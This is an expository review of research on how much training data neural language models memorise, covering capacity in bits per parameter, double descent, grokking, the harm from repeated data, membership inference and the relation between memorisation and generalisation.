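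Adding layers also leaves the number of bits per parameter nearly unchanged. At a width of 8, going from one layer to sixteen raised the largest number of facts the model could memorise from 730 to 4,850, which is less than a sixteenfold increase. But each fact in the larger dataset carries more bits, and the embedding table has to grow with the number of facts. Accounting for both gives about 2.0 bits per parameter for one layer and 1.9 for sixteen.

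In the same paper, OLMo-3, a newer design, memorised 6,240 facts at a width of 6, while GPT-2 needed a width of 14.3 to memorise as many. If OLMo-3 uses a single embedding table for input and output, it stores about 5.3 bits per parameter, well above the other estimates. If it uses two separate tables, the figure is about 2.7.

The evidence about tuning holds whichever parameters are counted. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the non-embedding part of the model had to grow faster than the number of facts. Fully tuned models also needed less width for datasets in which some facts followed from others, such as "A is B's sibling" and "B is A's sibling", than for random facts, a benefit that disappeared with limited tuning. Lu and colleagues' finding that reversed facts take up as much space as new ones may therefore partly reflect how they trained their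 models.

### Square-root bounds

A theoretical result also seems to contradict the linear law. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) proved in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* that a transformer can memorise one label for each of N sequences using a number of parameters that grows only as √N, apart from logarithmic factors. They also proved that no transformer of the kind they studied can do this with fewer. By this rule, memorising a hundred times as many labels would take only ten times as many parameters.

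The construction saves parameters by packing more information into each one, which requires about √N bits of precision per parameter. Ignoring the logarithmic factors, a million yes-or-no labels would take 1,000 parameters of 1,000 bits each, or a million bits in total. Kajitsuka and Sato point out that this total cannot be much lower, because there are 2^N ways to assign N such labels, and distinguishing them takes at least N bits. With 16-bit parameters, a million labels would need at least 62,500 parameters, and ten million would need ten times as many.

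The theorem also requires any two token vectors in the sequences to be either identical or clearly separated. It takes those vectors as given, so its parameter count excludes the embedding table. Kajitsuka and Sato note that including a table makes the count depend on the vocabulary, which can remove the square-root saving. Basareh and colleagues compare the slow growth they report in non-embedding parameters with the square-root bound, but both exclude the embedding table, which holds most of the facts in their largest models.

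Theoretical results also depend on what the model has to memorise. *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer needs parameters in proportion to the number of contexts multiplied by the vocabulary size. In that setting, the model must learn a probability for every possible next token after each context, which is far more than a single label.

In practice, parameters have a fixed precision, so capacity cannot grow faster than the number of parameters. The theorems don't establish how much of that capacity training can use. Morris and colleagues' models with 16-bit parameters used about 3.5 of the 16 bits per parameter.

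### Faster memorisation in larger models

Larger models also need fewer exposures to memorise something, even when the data are random strings, and their larger capacity does not explain this. Nguyen and colleagues attribute it to meta-memorisation, their term for a model becoming faster at memorising strings after it has memorised many others.

Besides the faster learning of a second set of strings, their evidence includes the order in which models learned the strings within one set. Rare strings needed fewer exposures than common ones. In models with twelve layers, a string that appeared a tenth as often as another needed only about a fifth as many exposures. If a model stored the same number of bits at each exposure, every string would need the same number of exposures. The models learned the rare strings later in training, so they must have been storing more per exposure by then.

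Nguyen and colleagues turned this into an estimate of the speed of memorisation. Suppose the string of rank k appears with a frequency proportional to 1/k and needs a number of exposures proportional to k^−α. The time until the model memorises it is then proportional to k^(1−α). For this to happen, the number of bits stored per exposure must grow with training time t as

r(t) ∝ t^(α / (1 − α))

The measured α was about 0.7 for twelve-layer models and 0.85 for one-layer models, which gives exponents of about 2.3 and 5.7. With an exponent of 2.3, doubling the training time makes the model store about five times as much per exposure. These exponents are rough because small changes in α change them a lot. They were nearly the same for models of all sizes, but larger models kept speeding up for longer.

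Song and Ye offer another explanation, based on how full a model is. In their experiments, the time needed to memorise random labels depended mainly on f, the dataset's information content divided by the model's capacity:

epochs ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.1 × f)

By this formula, a dataset that would fill half of a model's capacity takes about 3,100 epochs. The same dataset takes about 190 epochs in a model twice as large, where it fills a quarter of the capacity, and about 21 in a model ten times as large as the first. The formula leaves out runs that had not finished after 5,000 epochs, so it probably underestimates the time for fuller models.

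This explanation fits the differences between models of different sizes, but it can't explain why Nguyen and colleagues' models learned a second set of strings faster than the first, because both sets contained the same amount of information and each model's capacity had not changed. Larger models could both start with more spare capacity relative to the data and become better at memorising.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute meta-memorisation to the different roles of attention and feed-forward layers. Attention layers bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and feed-forward layers then process each position separately. In their account, attention learns a general way to identify a string from its opening bits, and the feed-forward layers store what comes next in each string. The model has to store new content for a new set of strings, but it can reuse its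 way of identifying them. Larger models have more or wider attention heads, which carry this information, so they can pass on more detail about each string.

To test this, the researchers took a one-layer model that had learned a second set of strings and forgotten the first. When they restored its old feed-forward parameters and kept its new attention parameters, the model could again predict the first set better than chance. In another test, a simple classifier used the output of the attention layer to identify which of 1,000 new strings the model was reading. It was more than 80% accurate from early in training, but its accuracy stayed well below 50% when it used the feed-forward output. A simplified mathematical model of the process also relearned faster after a switch. But that model stores every string automatically, so it supports only the part of the account about identification.

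Other experiments suggest that this division of work is not universal. Allen-Zhu and Li removed the feed-forward layers from their models, which still stored close to 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures. Ravfogel and colleagues froze the feed-forward layers of a trained model and reset its subject embeddings to match new facts. The model could then recall those facts using the same feed-forward layers, which had learned only how to select the right answer from the embeddings. Where a transformer stores memorised information can therefore depend on the task and the model's design.

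## What happens when the data outgrow the model's capacity

A model can hold only a limited number of bits, but developers can keep adding training text. Dividing the model's capacity by the number of training tokens gives the average number of bits it can store per token. Most current models have far too little capacity to store all their training text, yet they memorise some passages word for word.

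### Capacity per training token

At 3.6 bits per parameter, the headline estimate of Morris and colleagues, a model with N parameters and D training tokens has

capacity per token = 3.6 × N / D bits

The table applies this formula to the compute-efficient allocation of Kaplan and colleagues and to some actual models. The calculation combines the capacity from one paper with the allocation from the other, and does not appear in either paper.

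| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Capacity per token (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 allocation, 1 petaflop-day | 1.3 billion | 20 billion | 0.23 |
| 2020 allocation, 165 petaflop-days | 54 billion | 79 billion | 2.4 |
| 2020 allocation, 10,000 petaflop-days | 1.1 trillion | 240 billion | 16 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 2.1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 0.002 |

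Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that the entropy of language is 1.7 nats, or about 2.45 bits, per token. A model that had learned every general regularity of the language would still need about that many bits per token to store the exact wording of its training text. Under their 2020 allocation, parameters grow faster than data, so capacity per token rises with compute and reaches 2.45 bits near 165 petaflop-days. With a larger budget, a model would have room for its whole training set. Kaplan and colleagues also give a formula for training at the critical batch size, which uses twice as many tokens. That would halve the capacity per token and raise the threshold to roughly 700 petaflop-days.

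A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter has 0.18 bits of capacity for each training token, whatever its size. This is about 7% of the information in the text. Llama 3 8B was trained on far more tokens per parameter, so it has only about one bit of capacity for every 500 tokens.

These numbers are ceilings on average memorisation, and the actual amount is probably well below them. The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from models that saw the same random strings many times. A language model sees most of its text only once or a few times, and models store less with fewer exposures. Its parameters also have to hold grammar, common facts and whatever else helps with new text, which models trained on random strings don't need. GPT-3's ceiling of 2.1 bits per token therefore doesn't mean that it held most of its training data. The ceilings are also approximate, since better training might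 fit more than 3.6 bits into a parameter.

### Memorising ordinary text

Morris and colleagues studied both sides of the threshold by repeating their random-string experiments with text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. They cut the text into sequences of 64 tokens and removed duplicates a second time, because 1–2% of the shortened sequences were otherwise identical. They then trained models of several sizes on datasets of several sizes.

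When a dataset was small enough to fit within every model's capacity, the models memorised about the same amount. As the dataset grew, a model's total unintended memorisation rose until the model was roughly at capacity, then fell. Morris and colleagues conclude that the models replaced details of particular sequences with more general knowledge.

Part of the fall may come from the method of measurement, which used a large reference model with better general predictions than the small ones. If a small model would need 260 bits to encode a sequence it had never seen, and needs 240 after training on it, it has retained 20 bits about that sequence. But if the reference model needs only 220 bits, the formula for unintended memorisation gives zero. As the dataset grows, this happens with more sequences, and the measured total drops even if the small model still holds some details of them.

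The test loss rose as the dataset approached a model's capacity, then dropped quickly once the dataset exceeded it, at around 100,000 sequences depending on the size of the model. For the model with 6.86 million parameters and a capacity of 25.1 million bits, 100,000 sequences work out to 3.9 bits of capacity per token, which is of the same order as the information in each token of the text. Researchers use the term double descent for this kind of curve, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a model or dataset grows.

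A fall in test loss after the data outgrow a model's capacity can come from reduced overconfidence alone. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model with no room to store each sequence separately has to share information between sequences, and that this sharing produces generalisation. Test loss does start to fall when this explanation predicts, but they found the same peak in loss with random strings, which have no patterns to share. Every token in those strings is equally likely, so the best possible test loss is 11 bits per token. A model that has memorised its training strings does worse than that because it makes confident wrong predictions about new ones. When there are too many strings to memorise, its predictions become less confident and the loss falls back towards 11 bits.

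In extraction tests, models given 32-token prompts could complete every sequence in the smallest training sets. The share they could complete fell as the training set grew, but it levelled off above zero, at almost exactly the share for 10,000 sequences the models had never seen. Morris and colleagues attribute all the remaining extraction on large datasets to generalisation.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) supports this with a model trained on a realistic amount of text. The researchers found 1,000 sequences that OLMo-2-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, completed word for word, many of them from software licences. They removed every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model, which still completed a significant fraction of the sequences. But near-copies could have remained in the data, so the new model may have relied on a slightly different version of the same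 licence. A model could also have memorised a few individual sequences even when average rates are equal.

### Recognising training data

A model can retain traces of a passage without being able to reproduce it. Membership inference uses these traces to guess whether a passage was in the training data. Morris and colleagues used the simplest method, guessing "yes" whenever the model's loss on the passage was below a chosen cutoff. They scored the guesses with F1, which combines the share of "yes" guesses that are right with the share of training passages correctly identified. Random guessing scores 0.5 here, and perfect guessing scores 1.

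Membership inference always scored higher than extraction, and in some cases it scored 0.97 when the extraction rate was zero. It became harder as the dataset grew relative to the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to this relationship, with F1 close to 1 for tiny datasets and approaching 0.5 for very large ones. (The formula as printed has the ratio upside down and would give the opposite result.)

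They then used the curve to choose dataset sizes for two larger models, both with the GPT-2 design:

| Parameters | Predicted F1 | Observed F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 0.55 | 0.534 |
| 124 million | 0.75 | 0.657 |
| 124 million | 0.95 | 0.980 |
| 1.56 billion | 0.55 | 0.546 |
| 1.56 billion | 0.75 | 0.711 |
| 1.56 billion | 0.95 | 0.959 |

The paper says the predictions are generally within 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, but only two of the six are. The curve has the right overall shape and is least accurate in the middle, where it is steepest. It implies that this method would do no better than chance on an average passage for models trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter. That prediction applies to text without duplicates and to a test based only on loss.

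### Double descent and the 2020 experiments

*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) had already reported a peak in test error in image classifiers and translation models. It located the peak using effective model complexity, the largest number of training examples that a given training procedure can fit with almost zero error. This measure depends on how hard the examples are to fit, unlike a capacity in bits. It also rises with training time, so a model can pass through the peak by training for longer.

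Nakkiran and colleagues found that test error peaked when the effective model complexity was close to the number of training examples, so adding data could make a model worse. When they increased the training set in one translation experiment from 4,000 to 18,000 sentence pairs, the peak moved to larger models, and some models near the new peak did worse than they had with less data.

Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that a model barely able to fit its training set has effectively only one way to do so, so fitting even slightly noisy examples distorts its predictions everywhere else. A much larger model can fit the same examples in many ways, and training tends to find one that also works on new examples. Theory supports this account for linear models, but for deep networks they offer it as an intuition.

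Kaplan and colleagues reported no such transition. The range of their experiments does not fully explain why, because it covered both sides of the threshold. On the full WebText2 dataset, their largest model had about 0.24 bits of capacity per token, a tenth of what it would have needed to hold the text. A model of about 700 million parameters, trained on a subset of 22 million tokens, had more than 100 bits per token.

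Early stopping is a better explanation, because it ended these runs before the models could fit their training text completely. Nakkiran and colleagues note that double descent often disappears with ideal early stopping, because the training error never reaches zero, although they found an exception in image classification. Dropout, which Kaplan and colleagues used in some runs, has a similar effect. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the 2019 work, describes double descent as appearing without early stopping or similar restraints. Nakkiran and colleagues trained their translation models without dropout for a fixed 80,000 steps.

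Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) suggest in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that these restraints may explain why neither Kaplan's nor Hoffmann's experiments showed double descent. A simpler reason in the case of Hoffmann and colleagues is that their models never saw the same text twice, so none could reach zero error by going over the same examples.

When training repeats text, having too much capacity for the data is harmful. In the more flexible law of Lovelace and colleagues, the penalty for repetition grows more than proportionally with the number of parameters per distinct token, so doubling the model's size on the same text more than doubles the penalty.

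### Two meanings of grokking

Morris and colleagues write that "grokking" begins when a model's capacity is full. They compare separate models trained on datasets of increasing size, whereas the word originally described a delay between fitting the training data and generalising within a single training run.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer on half of all possible division problems in arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round after 96 like the hours on a clock. The model got almost all the training problems right within 1,000 steps. It showed little sign of solving the other half until 100,000 steps, and took nearly a million to get almost all of them right. With larger training sets, the delay mostly disappeared.

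In terms of capacity, this is nearly the opposite of what Morris and colleagues describe. The answers to the 4,656 training problems contain about 31,000 bits. The transformer had about 400,000 parameters, excluding embeddings, so it could hold about 314,000 bits even at Song and Ye's low estimate of 0.785 bits per parameter. It learned the general rule with about 90% of its capacity to spare, so a lack of capacity cannot have forced it to generalise. Spare capacity did not guarantee generalisation either. On one more complicated formula, the models memorised the training examples but failed to generalise within the allowed training time, even when the training set included 95% of the answers.

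Song and Ye looked for the model size at which grokking begins. Some models with far more capacity than they needed to memorise the training set learned the general rule without delay, although one would expect grokking to begin as soon as a model has enough capacity to memorise it.

They explain this as a race between memorising and generalising. For each model size, they measured how long the model took to learn random labels containing as much information as the training set, and how long it took to solve unseen division problems. The smallest models learned neither the training problems nor the unseen ones in the time allowed. Somewhat larger models generalised faster than they memorised, so there was no delay. As models grew further, memorisation time fell more steeply than generalisation time, so the models memorised the training set first and learned the general rule later.

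Across ten prime numbers, the model size at which the two times were equal had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which grokking began. Grokking typically began at a size about 32% smaller than this prediction. Song and Ye also predicted that for primes above about 168, no model of any size would grok in all ten of its training runs. Some models did so at 173, 181 and 191, but none did at 193, 197 or 199.

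So models don't have to fill their capacity before they generalise. Morris and colleagues' models may have appeared to do so because long training gave them time to finish memorising. But Song and Ye's evidence comes only from small transformers doing modular arithmetic, and their measure of generalising time can include some memorising. Jeffares and van der Schaar report that attempts to find standard grokking in realistic settings had failed. A language model that reads most of its text only once also has little opportunity to fit all of it perfectly and then generalise much later.

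### Which passages models still store

A model's average capacity per token is a poor guide to how much of any particular passage it has memorised. Llama 3 8B has 0.002 bits of capacity per training token, but its total capacity of 29 billion bits could store about 12 billion tokens in full if it stored nothing about the rest. A novel of 100,000 tokens contains about 245,000 bits, or a millionth of the capacity of Llama 3.1 70B, the model from which Cooper and colleagues recovered nearly all of the first Harry Potter book.

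Many of the passages that models store are repeated in the training data. *FictionalQA* (2025) calls the link between repetition and extraction the most widely corroborated result in memorisation research, and *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) lists repetition among the clearest predictors of memorisation.

Models also copy passages that are rare in their training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined text that Comma, a model trained on openly licensed and public-domain documents, produced without a prompt. Comma copied at least 50 consecutive tokens from its training data in 1,767 outputs. In 40% of these outputs, the first 50 tokens of the longest copied span occurred at least 100 times in the training data, but in 18% they occurred only once.

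*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) studied the Pythia models, which outside researchers can examine at many stages of training. After excluding code and sequences that repeat themselves, it separated memorised sequences that occur up to five times in the training data from those that occur more often. In the billion-parameter model, much of the memorisation happened early in training. That model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so it had only 0.012 bits of capacity per token.

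Unusual wording also affects what a model memorises. Morris and colleagues found that a model with 20 million parameters, trained on deduplicated FineWeb sequences, had most strongly memorised the sequences with the rarest words. Of the 20 most memorised sequences, 17 contained text in languages such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce one whole Japanese sequence from its first token. A mostly English dataset contains few other examples from which a model can learn general patterns of Japanese.

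Morris and colleagues describe this model as trained past its capacity, but their figures suggest it may have had room for all the text. They give the size of its training set as 65,536 sequences in one place and 260,000 in another. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model had 17 bits of capacity per token with the smaller set and about 4 with the larger. The result shows which sequences the model memorised most strongly, but the larger models provide better evidence of storage far past the threshold.

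### A small subset repeated many times

Storing repeated passages can also make a model worse at everything else. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained each model on 100 billion tokens. In their main experiments, 90% of these tokens were unique and the other 10% came from a small, repeated subset.

Repeating a subset of the training data harmed a model with 800 million parameters most when the subset contained about 100 million tokens, each repeated 100 times. The model's test loss rose nearly to that of a model with 340 million parameters, even though 90% of its training text was still unique. Repeating a larger subset a few times, or a tiny subset thousands of times, did little harm. The harm peaked when the model's loss on the repeated text approached zero.

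Hernandez and colleagues give a rough calculation of why training would lead a model to memorise repeated data even though its predictions on new text get worse. A model with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, and one with 400 million has about 2.2. If the larger model memorises the repeated 10% of its training data perfectly but gets as bad as the smaller one on the rest, its average training loss is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98 nats. That is slightly below 2.0, so training favours memorising.

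Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the damage is greatest when a model can only just memorise the subset and must use much of its capacity to do so. Later capacity measurements partly support this idea. At 2.0 nats, or 2.9 bits, per token, the subset contains about 290 million bits. This is only a tenth of the model's capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter, but over a third at the 1 bit per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured after 100 exposures. Hernandez and colleagues did not measure how many parameters the repeated text occupied.

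The number of repeats that did harm depended on the size of the model. With 1,220 repeats, models of 10 million to 100 million parameters performed like models 0.55 times their size, while a model with a billion parameters performed like one 0.8 times its size. With 122 repeats, models of around a billion parameters suffered most. Extrapolating this trend, Hernandez and colleagues predicted that only two repeats would noticeably harm models as large as GPT-3 if they also trained on 100 billion tokens. They expected less harm in practice, because such models train for longer. Muennighoff and colleagues found that four passes did little harm, but their result is not directly comparable because they repeated the whole dataset.

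Repeated training data damaged some abilities more than the test loss showed. Hernandez and colleagues tested models on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book repeated 11 times in a row, which a model can predict well by copying from its prompt. When repeated data made up 3% of the training tokens, the most harmful number of repeats reduced performance on this task to that of a model a third of the size. On ordinary test text, the same training was equivalent to shrinking the model by a factor of at most 1.15.

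This kind of copying works for any text, so Hernandez and colleagues treat it as a form of generalisation. It probably relies on induction heads, pairs of attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. At the same 3% level, the models' ability to find the earlier occurrence fell to that of a model about 32% smaller.

The researchers also trained a damaged model further on Python code. It soon forgot most of the repeated passages, but it still learned Python less well than a model trained on Python from scratch.

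## What counts as generalisation

Generalisation is correct prediction on material that is not in the training data. It takes several forms, and a model can get much worse at one form while barely changing at another, as Hernandez and colleagues found in their experiments on repeated data.

### Four kinds of new material

| New material | Example |
|---|---|
| More text of the same kind | A model trained on web pages predicts other web pages |
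| Text of another kind | A model trained on web pages predicts novels |
| New combinations of known parts | A model that has read about purple hats and red accordions can handle a sentence about a purple accordion |
| Cases where surface statistics mislead | A model answers that two kilograms of feathers weigh more than one of steel, although a familiar riddle with equal weights has the answer "the same" |

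The test loss in a scaling law measures how well a model predicts more text of the kind it was trained on, because the test text comes from the same collection. Kaplan and colleagues also tested other kinds of text and found a nearly constant gap between the loss on those and the loss on ordinary test text. Ordinary test text does include new combinations and cases where surface statistics mislead, but they affect the average loss only in proportion to how often they occur. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a rule that surface statistics contradict, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 nats to zero. The average loss would fall by 0.005 nats, well below the random variation of roughly 0.02 that Kaplan and colleagues found between training runs.

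A correct prediction on new text may also come from a shortcut. Liu and Lu (2026) point out in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* that unseen examples often share local patterns with the training data, so high test accuracy does not show that a model has learned the underlying rule. Artificial data can avoid this problem.

In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) trained small transformers on an invented language with 60 words in six categories of ten. Each sentence has one word from each category. Five categories always come in the same order, and the sixth comes either first or last. These rules allow 2 million sentences, so encoding one using only the grammar takes log₂(2,000,000), or about 20.9 bits. A model that needs fewer bits for its training sentences must have stored information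 about those particular sentences.

Early in training, the code lengths of training sentences and of new combinations fell together towards 20.9 bits in all three models tested. The smallest model stayed there, but the largest went below 20.9 bits on training sentences and became much worse at predicting new combinations. These models generalised before they memorised, whereas Morris and colleagues propose that generalisation begins once a model's capacity is full. The largest model's decline on new combinations came during a run of a million steps on a small artificial language, so it may not occur in models trained on varied text for only a few passes.

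### Networks that fit random labels

In classical learning theory, a model generalises because it is too limited to fit arbitrary data, so memorising and generalising look like opposites. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that this theory could not explain the success of neural networks.

"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" (Zhang et al., 2017) reports an experiment with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The 50,000 training photographs were given random labels. A network with 1.65 million parameters learned every random label, but on new photographs it was right 9.8% of the time, no better than guessing. Trained on the true labels with the same settings, it classified 86% of new photographs correctly. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 categories, another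 network learned 95% of about a million random labels.

The network's size, design and training settings were the same for true and random labels, so the labels caused the difference in test accuracy. The network could store all the random labels, which contain about 166,000 bits, or 0.1 bits per parameter, so a lack of capacity did not force it to generalise when trained on the true ones.

When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks still learned every training label, and test accuracy fell steadily as the proportion of random labels rose. The networks were learning the patterns that remained in the data while memorising the randomly labelled examples.

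In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained groups of 20 networks, each network from a different random starting point, and compared their predictions on new images. Networks trained on the true labels mostly made the same predictions. Networks that had learned the same random labels gave matching answers on the training images but made confident, conflicting predictions about new ones, so memorising the same examples had not led them to learn a common rule.

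### Learning rules and exceptions together

Many tasks require both a rule and a list of exceptions. An English speaker can form "jumped" from "jump" by a rule but has to remember that the past tense of "go" is "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) uses this example to introduce a mathematical model of learning both at once. Some of the training labels follow a rule and the others are random facts, but the learner does not know which are which. It has to recall the facts and apply the rule to new inputs.

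One study found that a learner with enough spare capacity can both learn a rule and memorise facts, although the two aims may conflict. The simple learners in the study had a penalty on large parameters. For some of them, the penalty that gave the best results on the rule made recall of the facts worse. Others could achieve both the best possible results on the rule and perfect recall. In an experiment with photographs, deep networks showed much less conflict than simple learners.

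The blog post *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* explains how a model can store exceptions without harming its other predictions, which researchers call benign overfitting. A stored exception may change predictions only for very similar inputs, while the model still uses the general pattern elsewhere. *Memory Dial* (2026) describes a training method that puts adjustable pressure on a language model to memorise. In GPT-2 Small, more pressure raised accuracy on test questions the model had seen in training but left accuracy on unseen questions almost unchanged. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy on unseen questions changed by 0.002 between the lowest and highest settings.

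### Feldman's argument for storing rare cases

Memorising can also make a model better at predicting new examples. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that in some classification tasks it is necessary for near-optimal accuracy. The argument has four premises:

1. Each class contains many subpopulations, such as one species of bird photographed from one angle. Most are rare, but together the rare ones make up a substantial share of the data.
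2. A learner predicts poorly on a subpopulation until it has seen an example, and noticeably better afterwards.
3. Many subpopulations appear exactly once in the training set.
4. A learner cannot tell from a single example whether it will meet that subpopulation again or whether the example is a fluke.

If these premises hold, a learner must memorise the labels of individual examples, including flukes, to get close to the best possible accuracy. Feldman counts a label as memorised if a model is much more likely to give it when the example was in the training data than when it wasn't, which is the same comparison used in counterfactual memorisation.

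Suppose a model has to sort photographs into ten classes after training on 1,000 of them. Half of all photographs come from common subpopulations, which the model learns easily. The other half come from 1,000 rare subpopulations, each making up 0.05% of all photographs. On average, about 610 of the rare subpopulations will be missing from the training set, 300 will appear once and 90 will appear more than once.

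The 300 subpopulations that appear once in the training set account for 15% of new photographs. A model that stores their labels classifies those new photographs correctly, while a model that guesses gets a tenth of them right. If both models classify the more frequent subpopulations correctly and guess on those missing from the training set, storing the labels lowers test error from about 41% to 27%. If 50 more of the training photographs were flukes, storing their labels would not help, but the model would have no way to identify them.

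Feldman's theorem gives the cost of not storing single examples. In expectation, a learner's test error exceeds the best achievable error by at least

τ × (number of single examples it labels wrongly)

where τ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. In Feldman's own example, 50,000 training examples come from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, with the second most common half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the training examples are then the only ones of their kind. With ten classes, failing to fit them adds about 7 percentage points to a best achievable error of about 15%.

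Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory by training 2,000 networks on random subsets of ImageNet. About 32% of the training images had high memorisation scores. Removing all of these lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing as many at random. The memorised images were slightly more useful than random ones.

More direct evidence came from 1,641 pairs of images in which memorising a training image made the networks noticeably more accurate on a particular test image. The test images in these pairs made up 2.9% of the test set, and most of them depended on a single training image. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) found a similar pattern in language tasks, where removing the most memorised training examples reduced accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

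The argument fails if nearly all single examples are flukes, because τ is then close to zero and storing them brings almost no benefit. It also fails if a learner can work out a rare example's label from other examples, because it then does not need to memorise that example. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, also questions how well the theory applies to typical datasets and warns that memorising can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong.

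Feldman's argument applies only partly to language models, mainly because it concerns labels. The nearest equivalent in text might be a rarely mentioned fact, such as a minor poet's birthplace. A model would need to store the fact to answer questions about it, but not the exact wording of the page that contained it. The argument therefore gives a reason to store rare facts but does not explain word-for-word recall of whole passages. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's work and suggests that stored facts may also help with new combinations.

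### A bound for compute-optimal models

Researchers have also tried to prove limits on the gap between a language model's training loss and its loss on new text. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, but only for a narrow form of generalisation. In this form, each training token is redrawn from the true distribution of possible continuations, while the text before it stays the same. The token-wise gap is the average loss on the redrawn tokens minus the training loss. A model that had memorised which token happened to come next would have a large gap.

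Their bound applies to a compressed and slightly smoothed version of the trained model. With high probability,

gap ≤ C log V + √(2C) + Σ√C + Q

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. C measures the size of the compressed model relative to the training data and is roughly the number of parameters per training token multiplied by the nats needed to store each parameter. Σ measures how much the loss varies around the value the model itself would expect, and Q is the loss added by compression. The paper gives typical values for a vocabulary of 50,000 and 3 bits per parameter:

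| Term | Typical value (nats per token) | Change as models grow |
|---|---|---|
| C log V | 1.22 | None |
| √(2C), the cost of smoothing | 0.47 | None |
| Σ√C, from variation in the loss | 0.03 | Falls |
| Q, from compression | 0.10 | Falls |

The total is about 1.8 nats, nearly as large as a typical training loss of 2 nats. Finzi and colleagues measured the terms on Pythia models and found that Σ and Q fell as model size increased, but these two terms make up only a small part of the bound. A smaller upper bound also does not prove that the actual gap is smaller, so the result is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

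A second version of the bound could shrink further. Finzi and colleagues estimated the most information a model could have taken from its training data, based on how far the loss fell during training. This limit grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, while the number of training tokens grew in proportion to the number of parameters. If the trend continues, C will also fall as models grow. But at a billion parameters, their fitted curve gives a limit of about 19 bits per parameter, more than a 16-bit parameter can hold. The estimate becomes tighter than a simple parameter count only at 20 to 30 billion parameters, well above the sizes they tested.

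The bound does not cover whole sequences, other kinds of text or the quality of what a model writes. It also does not explain why training loss falls with scale. Because the gap is an average, a model could have a small gap and still have memorised some passages.

### Inferring properties from categories

Some recent experiments measure memorisation and generalisation separately in the same model. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) studies a common kind of inference. People who learn that robins have a certain bone expect sparrows to have it too, but are less sure about whales.

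Sobotka and colleagues invented eight entities with made-up names and properties. They arranged the entities in a family tree, with closer relatives sharing more properties. The training sentences never mentioned the categories, so a model could learn them only from the pattern of shared properties. The researchers then resumed training Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion. For 5,000 steps, they mixed sentences about the entities into the models' usual training text.

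One entity also had an extra property that was never attributed to its closest relative in the sentences. The researchers measured memorisation by recording the probability that a model gave this property to the entity that had it, and induction by testing whether the model was more likely to give the closest relative this property than properties belonging to more distant entities.

The models made this inference, and the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties. But in both model families, the smallest model showed the strongest induction. The larger Pythia models memorised the facts faster and showed less induction over the first 1,000 steps. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model can store each fact so quickly that grouping the entities helps it less, but they did not test this explanation directly.

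The result applies to a fixed amount of data about very few entities. The sentences contained only 55 facts and appeared in every batch for 5,000 steps, far more often than most rare facts would. The models also differed in learning rate as well as size, because each kept the rate from its original training. Training on more ordinary text before the experiment strengthened induction, so developers who increase data along with model size might not see the same decline.

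It is also debatable whether the larger models were wrong. The closest relative appeared in thousands of training sentences but never with the extra property, so a model that predicted those sentences perfectly would give that combination a very low probability. The larger models' weaker induction may partly reflect a closer fit to the training text.

### Learning arithmetic from wrong answers

In an arithmetic task with a definite rule, larger networks could generalise better even though they also memorised wrong answers. Liu and Lu trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 113, the same kind of arithmetic as in the grokking experiments. They used half of the 12,769 possible problems for training and replaced up to 80% of the training answers with random wrong ones, but kept the test answers correct. Once the networks were large enough to fit every training answer, making them larger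 generally raised test accuracy or left it unchanged, though the result depended on the network's design and training settings.

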